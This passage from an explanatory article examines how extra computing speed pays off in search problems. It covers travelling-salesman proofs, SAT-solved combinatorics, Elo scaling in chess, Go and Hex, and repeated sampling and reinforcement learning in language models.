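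The record for road maps is now the Korean tour, whose proof needed only 2,121 subproblems. The same group's 2016 proof for a tour of 49,603 historic sites in the United States needed 830,505 subproblems, according to the University of Waterloo.

A good tour also speeds up the proof, just as the £8,700 load let the solver discard the remaining groups of loads. The Korean proof used the length of Helsgaun's tour to rule out links that no shorter tour could contain.

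For larger problems, heuristics get so close to the optimum that little improvement is possible. The figures below come from the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* and *3D Star TSPs*.

| Stops | Number | Best known tour is longer than the optimum by at most |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 119,614 | 0% (proved optimal) |
| Cities around the world | 1,904,711 | 0.0471% |
| Stars | 2,079,471 | 0.00074% |
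| Stars | 265,637,087 | 0.023% |
| Stars | 1,331,906,450 | 0.38% |

Of the two problems with about two million stops, the world tour is the smaller, but its gap is more than 60 times as large. Its lower bound dates from 2007, so much of that gap may come from a weak bound rather than a poor tour.

In October 2025 Yuichi Nagata cut 44 metres from Helsgaun's 7.5-million-kilometre travelling-salesman tour of the world. The best known tour is now 0.02% shorter than the one Helsgaun found in September 2003. Two decades of faster computers and better heuristics could shorten the 2003 tour only slightly, because it was already within 0.07% of the lower bound on the length of any such tour.

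Proving a bound can take a great deal of computing. The University of Waterloo reports that Google used a network of 1,000 computers to solve the relaxed problem for the tour of 265 million stars. Solving it still didn't prove that the tour was optimal.

### Proofs that needed massive computing

Some famous combinatorial questions did need enormous computations, but only after mathematicians and programmers had removed most of the space.

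| Question | Original space | Part examined | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wins at checkers with perfect play? | about 5 × 10²⁰ positions | about 10¹⁴ calculations | dozens of computers, from 1989 to 2007 |
| Boolean Pythagorean triples | about 10²³⁵⁵ colourings | just under a trillion cases | 800 cores for two days |
| Schur number five | about 3 × 10¹¹² colourings | over 10 million subproblems | about 14 processor-years |

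Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced in 2007 that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They worked backwards from the end of the game to calculate the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forwards from the start until each line of play reached a position with a known result. To prove that a player can at least draw, a program must consider every reply by the opponent but only one good move for the player, so it can ignore most positions. The project took about one calculation for every five million possible positions in the game.

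The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. They first removed numbers that could not affect the answer, which left about 3,700. The number of ways to colour these still has more than 1,100 digits.

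One program then split the problem into a million parts by fixing the colours that forced the most others. A clause-learning solver showed that no part had a solution. It could discard huge numbers of colourings at once, because a contradiction among the colours of a few numbers rules out every colouring that contains it. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

Heule used similar methods to find Schur number five, the largest n for which five colours are enough to colour the numbers from 1 to n so that no a, b and a + b all share a colour. The answer, announced in 2017, is 160. The proof took up two petabytes, ten times as much space as the proof for Pythagorean triples.

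Parallel computing suited both colouring problems, as it had the Korean tour. But a single core could have done the work of the 800 cores in about four years, so in this case the extra cores shortened a search that was already feasible. Exhaustive search would have been hopeless on any number of cores.

### Solvers improved by AI

Language models can now help write solvers. In 2025 Cunxi Yu and colleagues at Nvidia used AI agents to rewrite entire satisfiability solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. Much like Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the agents repeatedly changed programs and kept the versions that scored best. Starting from solvers in a 2024 competition, they produced programs that solved about a dozen more problems, out of roughly 400, than the human-written winners of the 2025 competition.

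Yiwen Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite selected heuristics in a satisfiability solver. They reported a 50% improvement over the original solver and 30% over leading solvers. Even if a 50% improvement means half the running time, it equals only about three and a half years of the software progress that Koch and colleagues measured in integer programming. Satisfiability solvers may improve at a different rate, and heuristics that work well on the test problems may do worse on others.

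*FormuEvo* (2026) applies a language model to the formulation instead, searching for new ways to write an integer program so that existing solvers can solve it faster. Bixby's example with x and y shows why this could matter, since rewriting one line turned an endless search into a trivial one. But such a rewrite helps only problems with the same flaw.

None of these improvements is known to change how quickly the work grows with problem size in the worst case. The 3-SAT method in Twyman's article would, but it has not been confirmed.

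## What does a faster machine gain in chess, Go and Hex?

A chess player can win by finding better moves than the opponent, even if they aren't the best possible moves. Games therefore measure how often a faster searcher beats a slower one, which tests of solvers don't. They also suit experiments, because a programmer can match a program against a copy of itself with half as much time.

### The Elo scale

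Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The stronger player doesn't have to win 76% of games to score 76%, because winning 52% and drawing the rest gives the same total.

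The formula also gives the ratio of the stronger player's points to the weaker player's:

E / (1 − E) = 10^(D/400).

Each additional 400 Elo multiplies this ratio by ten, so Elo is a logarithmic scale. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and ratings from separate groups of players may not be comparable. For human players, 2,200 is roughly master level and 2,500 is grandmaster level. Garry Kasparov's rating peaked at 2,851.

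### Looking ahead in chess

Chess programs mostly follow Shannon's plan of looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions they reach. Looking d half-moves (single turns by one player) ahead produces bᵈ lines of play, where the branching factor b is about 35 in chess.

Alpha-beta pruning reduces this work without changing the result. Suppose a program has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead even after the opponent's best reply. It then considers move B, and the first reply it checks wins the program's queen. The program can reject B without checking the other 34 replies, because B is already worse than A.

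Pruning removes the most lines when the program always tries the best move first. The program then has to consider every reply by the opponent but only one answer to each, as in the proof that checkers is a draw. With b moves per position and a depth of d half-moves, the number of lines falls from b^d to about b^(d/2), which reduces a search eight half-moves deep from over 2 trillion lines to a few million. If the program tries the worst moves first, pruning removes nothing. Programs therefore search one half-move deep, then two, then three, and use the results of each round to order the moves in the next.

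*Rating Computer Science Via Chess* estimates that good move ordering lowers the effective branching factor, the number by which each extra half-move multiplies the work, to about 6. Later heuristics lower it to less than 2. One of them searches less promising moves to a smaller depth. Another lets the opponent move twice in a row and abandons the line if the opponent is still losing. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, these heuristics can cause mistakes, such as overlooking a forced checkmate.

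The extra depth that a speed-up buys follows from the log k / log b rule:

| Type of search | Effective branching factor | Half-moves added by a million-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Every line | 35 | 3.9 |
| Alpha-beta pruning at its best | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Alpha-beta pruning with later heuristics | 2 | 19.9 |
| Stockfish 17, searching 30 half-moves deep | 1.7 | 26 |

The last row uses measurements from *Useful data*, a page by the developers of Stockfish, a leading free chess program. In the last two rows, the program searches only some lines of play to the full depth.

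Regan describes an early experiment in which Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, played versions of it against each other and found that each extra half-move of search added about 200 Elo. A later experiment found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven. If each half-move adds 200 Elo and multiplies the work by 6, a tenfold speed-up adds 200 / log₁₀ 6, or about 257 Elo. The rating therefore rises with the logarithm of speed as long as each extra half-move adds the same amount.

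By 1990 researchers disagreed about how strong deeper search could make chess programs. Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues predicted that searching 14 or 15 half-moves deep, and further along important lines, would bring a rating of 3,400. Their project became IBM's Deep Blue, which had 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined 200 million positions a second. It lost a match to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. According to Regan, its strength fell between the two forecasts.

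### Guided tree search

Searching every line of play works badly in Go. The empty board offers 361 moves, so a million-fold speed-up adds just over two half-moves of lookahead without pruning and fewer than five with it. The programs that beat the best Go players used a neural network to decide which lines to follow. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself.

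The network makes two estimates for any position: the probability that each move is the right choice, and the likely result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search repeatedly follows a path from the current position to one it has not yet examined, and uses the network's estimate of the result to update an average for every move on the path. At each step along the way, it chooses the move with the highest value of

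Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability from the network, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the number of times it has visited the position, and c is a constant. In a recent chess program, Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, sets c to 1.5.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 60%, an average result of 0.20 and 79 tries, so its total is 0.20 + 0.11 = 0.31. Move B has a probability of 10%, an average result of 0.05 and 4 tries, so its total is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. The search tries B next, even though A has done better so far. If that try leaves B's average unchanged, B's total falls to 0.30 and the search returns to A.

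AlphaZero also learns from these searches. After each game, training adjusts the network's predictions towards the moves that the search tried most often and towards the game's actual result. Better predictions then make the next searches more useful. A faster computer can therefore help both by examining more positions before each move and by playing more training games beforehand.

### Six decades of programs

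*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. On average, programs with ten times the computing power were rated 242 Elo higher, which means an expected score of about 80% against the slower program. In Go, the difference was 246 Elo, based on data since 1990. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings in chess and 49% in Go.

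They found similar relationships outside games. Ten times the computing power was associated with three-day temperature forecasts that had a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error, more accurate predictions of protein structure, and fewer dry oil wells at BP. The protein estimate is based on only five programs. Two of them were versions of AlphaFold, which differed in method as well as computing power.

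Programmers also improved their methods during those decades, and the calculation behind the 88% figure attributes to computing power anything that improved steadily alongside it. The figure therefore does not show that faster hardware caused 88% of the progress in chess.

Thompson and colleagues argue on two grounds that more computing power causes better performance. Engineers in these fields run tests in which only the computing power changes, and organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that made no difference. These are good reasons to believe there is an effect, but they don't show how large it is.

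They also checked whether jumps in computing power came with jumps in performance. In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power came with a gain of 209 Elo. In chess, the estimate fell from 242 Elo to 93, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero. The test is demanding, because programmers may need several years to make good use of new hardware. Still, the result leaves 242 poorly supported as an estimate of the effect of speed alone in chess.

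### Changing only the speed

Matches between copies of the same program give better evidence. *Useful data* reports 1,000 games in which one copy of Stockfish had about eight minutes and the other about one. The copy with more time won 561, drew 434 and lost 5, a lead of 218 Elo. That is equivalent to 241 Elo for a tenfold speed-up. This is almost exactly the historical figure and somewhat more than the 200 Elo Deep Blue's designers assumed.

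Using eight processor threads for the original minute gained only 179 Elo. Parallel speed was less useful than serial speed because separate threads can't divide up a search perfectly.

The close match with the historical figure is partly luck, because the gain depends on how much the program already searches. Hippke showed this in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) with Stockfish 8, a version released in 2016. He repeatedly halved the number of positions the program could examine per move and measured the loss in rating. The first halving, from about 17 million positions, cost 14 Elo. The last, to about 4,300, cost 335. Combining the twelve halvings into groups of four gives a clearer picture:

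| Increase in positions examined per move | Gain in Elo | Expected score of the faster copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 899 | 99% |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 403 | 91% |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 97 | 64% |

Each row represents a 16-fold speed-up, but the gain in the first row is nine times the gain in the last.

The Elo loss measured at each halving is noisy. At the fast end, Hippke played only 100 games per halving. If 60% of those games were draws, chance would typically shift the estimate by about 20 Elo, so the true loss at the first halving, measured at 14 Elo, could easily be zero. He played 1,000 games per halving in the slower half, but the measured losses there still vary erratically.

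The point where the gains shrink also depends on the program. A doubling was worth less than 70 Elo above about one million positions per move for Stockfish 8, and above about four million for Houdini 3, a program from 2013. Meloni (2021), in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, found that the gains also shrank for Stockfish 13 in more than 110,000 games, though only a few hundred of them were played at the top limit of 256 million positions per move.

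### How draws limit ratings

Part of the flattening may come from the rules of chess. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Suppose a program can draw half its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. It then scores at least 25%, so no opponent can be rated more than 191 points higher. If it can draw only a fifth of its games, the limit is 382 points. Regan points out that this puts a ceiling on ratings. Near that ceiling, a faster program may find better moves without winning many more games.

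Draws can hide much of the difference in strength between two chess engines. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 72 Elo in one-minute games that began from balanced positions. The lead was 164 Elo when the games began from positions that favoured one side, where draws are less common.

Draws can't explain every case of diminishing returns. They are less common in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports matches between copies of a program called Obscuro, with 10,000 games for each doubling of its thinking time. Only 9% to 16% of the games were draws.

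| Thinking time per move | Score of the copy with more time |
|---|---|
| ⅛ second against 1/16 | 56.4% |
| ½ second against ¼ | 56.7% |
| 1 second against ½ | 54.0% |
| 4 seconds against 2 | 52.3% |
| 16 seconds against 8 | 52.3% |

The gain from a doubling fell from about 45 Elo to 16 and then stopped falling. Fog of War chess may have a different ceiling, because even a perfect player sometimes has to guess where the opponent's pieces are.

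### A modern program on a 1990s computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke also used Stockfish 8 to estimate how much chess programs had improved apart from hardware. He calculated that the program would reach Kasparov's level on a 1994 home computer with a 486 chip. IBM needed a supercomputer to reach that level in 1997. He estimated that better methods had reduced the computing power required by a factor of between 100 and 1,000.

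His 2021 article measured processor speeds more directly and moved the date to about 1997, when ordinary programs on home computers were still about nine years from that level. Other figures in the article suggest 1997 may be too late. In his table, Stockfish 8 reaches a rating of 2,850 at roughly 83,000 positions per move, which a 1995 Pentium could examine in about 13 seconds, while a tournament player has about three minutes per move. However, the program's rating came from games against other programs, so it may not match the human scale, and old computers had less memory than the experiment allowed.

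Regan describes a test in which a modern program on a smartphone easily beat a program ten years older that ran on hardware 50 times faster. Stockfish's developers say that version 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. They measured an advantage of about six times in ten-second games and sixteen times in one-minute games. The advantage may be larger in longer games because extra time helps the older program less and less.

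The developers report a further gain of up to 46 Elo for Stockfish 18, released in January 2026. At the historical rate of 242 Elo per tenfold speed-up, matching that gain with hardware alone would take a computer about 1.5 times faster. At the flat end of Hippke's curve, where a tenfold speed-up adds only about 80 Elo, it would take one nearly four times faster. These comparisons are rough because the figures come from different versions of the program, but they show that a better method can replace more hardware when extra speed adds little.

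### Hex on larger and larger boards

We can use Hex to see how the value of speed changes as the search space grows, because it can be played on boards of different sizes, whereas chess has one standard size. Two players take turns placing pieces on a grid of hexagons, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He saved copies of the networks during training and played the copies against one another. The strongest matched a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

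Each step up in board size required about seven times as much training computation to reach perfect play, or roughly 120,000 times as much from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Over the same range, the number of ways to leave each cell empty or fill it with either player's piece grows by a factor of about 2 × 10³⁴. The computation therefore grew far more slowly than the space, but still exponentially with board size. If the trend continued, a million-fold speed-up would extend perfect play by about seven board sizes, from 9 × 9 to 16 × 16.

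Below perfect play, ten times the training computation added about 500 Elo, whatever the size of the board. Perfect play took more computation to reach on a larger board, but the larger board didn't reduce the advantage of a player with more computing power than its rival.

Andy Jones compares this with a contest in which each player draws as many independent random numbers as their computing power allows, and the highest number wins. A player with k times the opponent's computing power wins k/(k + 1) of such contests, so doubling it wins two-thirds. In Hex, a gain of 500 Elo for ten times the computing power implies a score of about 70% for twice the computing power. Jones suggests that training may work like drawing from a pool of strategies, but says the similarity may be a coincidence.

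The size of the gain differs between games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-style networks on Connect Four and Pentago. Ten times the training computation added about 220 Elo in both games, although Connect Four allows at most 7 moves a turn and Pentago as many as 288. In these two games, at least, the number of options at each turn didn't determine the gain from extra computation. The gain in Hex was much larger. Neumann and Gros don't know why, but suggest that the design of the networks might explain it.

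### Training or thinking

Andy Jones also found that on the 9 × 9 board, ten times more training let a network play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search per move. This trade-off holds until the search covers only a single position.

He had expected search during play to need much less computation than training, because it only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position. But a player trains once and searches before every move, so training longer can reduce the total computation if the player will play many games.

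Braun's chess program shows how much search adds after training is finished. He started with a network that had no knowledge of chess strategy and trained it for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, which would cost about $43 to rent. It played 3.25 million games against itself. He then tested the finished network with different amounts of search:

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the previous row |
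|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Without search, the network played like a club player. With 100,000 searches, which take an estimated five seconds or less, its rating was far above any human's. However, Braun's scale is only loosely tied to human ratings. The scale uses Meloni's calibration of Stockfish 13, which relies on an older program's rating. That rating comes from a list whose scale is based on matches between computers and people.

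The gain from each tenfold increase fell steadily, as it did for Stockfish. Each match had only 100 games, so the last gain could be anywhere from about 70 to 200 Elo. Braun also ran more searches in parallel at the higher settings, which may have lowered the gain because parallel searches choose their paths without waiting for one another's results.

He then trained a network with about one-thirteenth as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to imitate the first. With 100,000 searches, the smaller network reached 2,873 Elo, slightly below the larger network's rating with 1,000, though each of the larger network's searches needed more computation.

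### Is a constant gain per doubling large or small?

If each doubling of speed adds the same number of Elo points, each further gain of that size takes twice as much computing power as the last. Thompson and colleagues argue that progress in these fields has depended on exponential growth in computing power and will slow down if computing stops getting cheaper.

But Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. Neumann and Gros show that a constant gain per doubling is the same thing as a power law in playing strength. If a tenfold speed-up adds c Elo, a player with k times the speed of an otherwise identical rival scores points in the ratio

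E / (1 − E) = k^α, where α = c/400.

At 242 Elo per tenfold increase in speed, α is about 0.6. A player ten times faster than its rival scores four points for every one the rival scores, and a player a thousand times faster scores 65. If the slope stayed the same over that range, a player a million times faster would score about 4,300.

| Source of the estimate | Elo per tenfold increase | Score with twice as much | Score with ten times as much |
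|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, training computation | 500 | 70% | 95% |
| Contest of independent draws | 400 | 67% | 91% |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 242 | 60% | 80% |
| Connect Four and Pentago, training computation | 220 | 59% | 78% |
| Stockfish 8, above 1.1 million positions per move | 81 | 53% | 61% |

Most of these gains are large for a player who only has to beat a similar rival, and even a small edge adds up over many contests. The last row is the main exception. Once both players search deeply enough, a tenfold speed advantage gives only a modest lead.

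The same speed-up helps very little in solving chess exactly. Regan reports that computers have worked out perfect play for all positions with up to seven pieces, in tables that fill 140 terabytes. An older set of five-piece tables takes up 7.1 gigabytes, so each extra piece multiplies the size by very roughly 140. If the work grows at the same rate, a million-fold speed-up would extend the tables by two or three pieces, to nine or ten of the 32 that start a game.

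The power law also doesn't predict how a fast machine will do against a person, because it compares players that use the same method. Deep Blue examined vastly more positions than Kasparov could, but it beat him by only one point over six games, because his judgement about which moves to consider made up for almost all of its speed advantage.

Lighthill's comparison of computer speed with the number of possible chess positions is the right one for solving the game. In a match, both players face the same vast number of positions, so the result depends on how well each searches compared with the other.

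## How far does more search take language models and automated discovery systems?

A language model writes its answer one short piece of text at a time and usually picks each piece partly at random, so asking it the same question twice can produce two different answers. A programmer can therefore search for a correct answer simply by asking many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is

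1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. With p = 1%, ten attempts succeed about 9.6% of the time, a hundred succeed 63% of the time and a thousand almost always succeed. Extra speed helps most while success is still unlikely, because ten times as many attempts then bring nearly ten times the chance.

### Fifty steps in a row

Small changes in a model's accuracy at each step can change p greatly. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. Then p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the model needs 194 attempts on average. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, p is about 7.7% and it needs only 13. Halving the error rate therefore shortens the search as much as making the model 15 times faster. For a proof of 100 steps, it shortens the search as much as making the model about 220 times faster.

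The log k / log b rule applies here too. At 90% accuracy per step, each extra step multiplies the average number of attempts by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so a million times as many attempts extend the longest proof within reach by 131 steps. Raising the accuracy to 95% instead roughly doubles the length. If a model can already find proofs of more than about 125 steps, the higher accuracy adds more steps than the million-fold increase in attempts.

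A verifier that checked every step would help more than either. The model could then redo only the step that failed, so at 90% accuracy it would take about 56 steps to get 50 correct ones, compared with 9,700 steps for 194 complete attempts. The panel of switches with a counter was easy to search for the same reason.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. A model's chance of success may be 50% on one problem and one in a million on the next, and this variation largely determines how much extra attempts help across a set of problems.

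### Thousands of attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on five kinds of task, including competition maths, programming contests, formal proofs and real faults in published software. For most tasks they collected 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, and they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct.

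| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software faults | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, competition maths | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| All Pythia models, programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

These models are now obsolete, but the results show that extra attempts can sometimes replace a better model. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the software faults for a total of $10.80, while one attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, fixed 24% for $39. On programming contest problems, however, Brown and colleagues found that a large model almost always did better than a small one that used the same amount of computing to make more attempts. The Pythia models solved none of the contest problems, perhaps because their training data contained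 less code.

### Why each extra attempt helps less

The DeepSeek model fixed only 56% of the software faults with 250 attempts at each, because the faults varied greatly in difficulty. If every attempt had the same 15.9% chance of success on every fault, 14 attempts at each would fix 91% of them and 250 would fix practically all.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how this variation shapes the overall curve. On any one problem, the chance of failure is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as the number of attempts grows. They confirmed this on 128 maths problems from the earlier experiment. Across the whole set, though, the average success rate followed a power law,

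−log(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model and the problems. When most problems have been solved, the left side is close to the share that remain unsolved.

A simple case shows how many exponential curves can average out to a power law. Suppose a set of problems has values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failure after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1).

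After 9 attempts, a tenth of the problems remain unsolved, and after 99, a hundredth. Early attempts solve the easy problems, so after k attempts, most of the remaining problems have a probability p of being solved on each try that is below about 1/k.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the exponent b depends on how many problems have a very small p. The average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). If b is ½, cutting the number of unsolved problems to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts.

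If the values of p are instead spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in attempts solves about the same number of new problems. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a similar relationship from a theoretical model in which a language model moves through a network of skills. Accuracy in this model rises linearly with the logarithm of test-time compute, the computation used to answer a question. The paper also distinguishes between using that compute to write many independent answers, which benefits from parallel speed, and using it to work longer on a single answer, which needs serial speed.

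A straight-line rise in accuracy has to end before it reaches 100%, and it can end much earlier. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 difficult maths problems whose answers a program can check.

| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
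| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would not score above 50% however many more times it was run. As a check, it ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten of the unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none of them. This test can't distinguish an impossible problem from a very hard one, because a problem that GPT-5 had a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving on each attempt would still be unsolved after 132 attempts about 88% of the time.

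Access to information helped with problems that more attempts did not solve. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system solved. Counting every problem solved in any run of any model raised the total to 57%, and Epoch AI guessed that the total would stay below 70% even if all those runs were repeated indefinitely.

In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on these tiers of the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems since the older models were tested, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is so wide that Fable 5 almost certainly solved many problems that the older models would not have solved in repeated runs.

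### When the checker makes mistakes

Generating more answers helps little if nobody can pick out the correct ones. Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama model up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of maths problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% after 100 attempts to 98.4% after 10,000. They then selected a final answer to each problem by majority vote or with another model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest increase in the share of correct final answers with either method was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

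Programmers often check code by running tests, but a faulty program may pass if the tests miss its mistake. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being correct and a probability f of being wrong but passing anyway. A system that keeps trying until a program passes will eventually return a correct one with probability

p / (p + f).

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so making a model faster doesn't change its accuracy. If f is 3%, a model with a p of 30% reaches 91% accuracy and a model with a p of 5% reaches 63%.

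Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on two collections of simple programming tasks. They took programs that passed the original tests and ran a much larger set of tests to find the ones that were wrong. Weaker models produced more of these false passes. Even with unlimited attempts, many of the weaker models would have been less accurate than GPT-4o on its first attempt.

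More attempts can even do harm if a faulty program is worse than no program. A model tends to solve the easy tasks early, so the tasks still open after several attempts are the hard ones, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be faulty. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they treated computing as free. In some cases it was zero, so a faster machine would have been useless, but better tests would have raised the limit. They also found that most of the effect came from a minority of tasks with poor tests.

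### Does reinforcement learning find new answers, or only find them sooner?

Training can raise p directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each training problem several times and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. This greatly improves performance on a single attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

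Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, the original version of a large model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that training raises a model's chance of solving one problem in a single attempt from 20% to 60% and lowers its chance of solving another from 1% to 0.01%. Its average success rate per attempt rises from 10.5% to about 30%. With 256 attempts at each problem, both the original and the trained model almost certainly solve the first, but the original solves the second 92% of the time and the trained model only 2.5%.

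Lucky guesses could explain some of the original models' success. The AIME, an American maths competition often used as a benchmark, has whole-number answers below 1,000, so 256 random guesses per problem would solve about 23% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the solutions. On an easier benchmark, an original model solved 25 problems only rarely, but for 24 of them at least one solution contained valid reasoning. Guessing can't explain much of that result, though the researchers could check only a handful of AIME problems this way.

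Most of the newer evidence also suggests that training mainly finds answers sooner:

- *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a model with 14 billion parameters raised its score on one attempt by 2.1 points, but lowered the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%.
- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training did bring a modest gain in reasoning, but much of the improvement came from better formatting of answers.

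Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced most of the improvement to a small share of the choices made while writing a solution. They ran the original and trained versions of a small model side by side on 120 AIME problems. The original wrote each solution, but where the two versions preferred different next pieces of text, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained version's choice. On one attempt, the original alone solved 10% of problems, the trained model 19.3%, and the combination 18.4%.

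Much of the benefit of training therefore came from a few better decisions. Just forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its score to 13.2%. The combination of the two models also kept more of the original's variety and solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Some of that lead may come from lucky guesses, since more varied answers are more likely to include the right number. The combination also uses more computing per attempt, because both models must run at every step.

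Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, present the strongest recent evidence that training can extend a model's reach. They first explain why ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to do this. A common version compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Problems just beyond the model's reach therefore have the least effect on its training.

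To remedy this, they found problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, showed it a stronger model's worked solutions to a few of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. They did this for three rounds with each of five models. The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The worked solutions gave the models information outside their own attempts, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have achieved this. Yue and colleagues also found that learning from a stronger model's solutions could extend the range of problems a model can solve.

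Part of the disagreement is about how many attempts a model should be allowed. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some chance would eventually produce any answer, so "unable to solve" means "unlikely to solve within a given number of attempts". If training raises the chance of success on each attempt from one in a billion to one in ten, most users would reasonably call that a new ability. But for a system fast enough to make hundreds of attempts, the version that does best on a single attempt may not be the best one to run.

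### Programs that evolve

Independent attempts waste whatever the earlier ones discovered. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the best earlier attempts as starting points for new ones. Systems of this kind work in a loop:

1. A user supplies a starting program and a scorer, which is another program that measures how good a result is.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far, along with their scores, and proposes changes to them.
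3. The scorer runs each new program and rejects any that fail.
4. The system adds the best new programs to its collection and draws on that collection for the next round.

The loop can get stuck if every program in the collection resembles the same early success, so these systems usually try to keep some variety.

*FormuEvo*, which rewrites integer programs so that solvers finish sooner, shows that such a search can need only a few dozen candidates. It keeps eight versions at a time and produces eight more in each of five rounds, for a total of 48 including the initial eight. Some new versions combine two earlier ones, and others alter a single good one. The scorer tests each version on 100 small problems, measures the solver's running time, and rejects the version if any answer differs from the known optimum.

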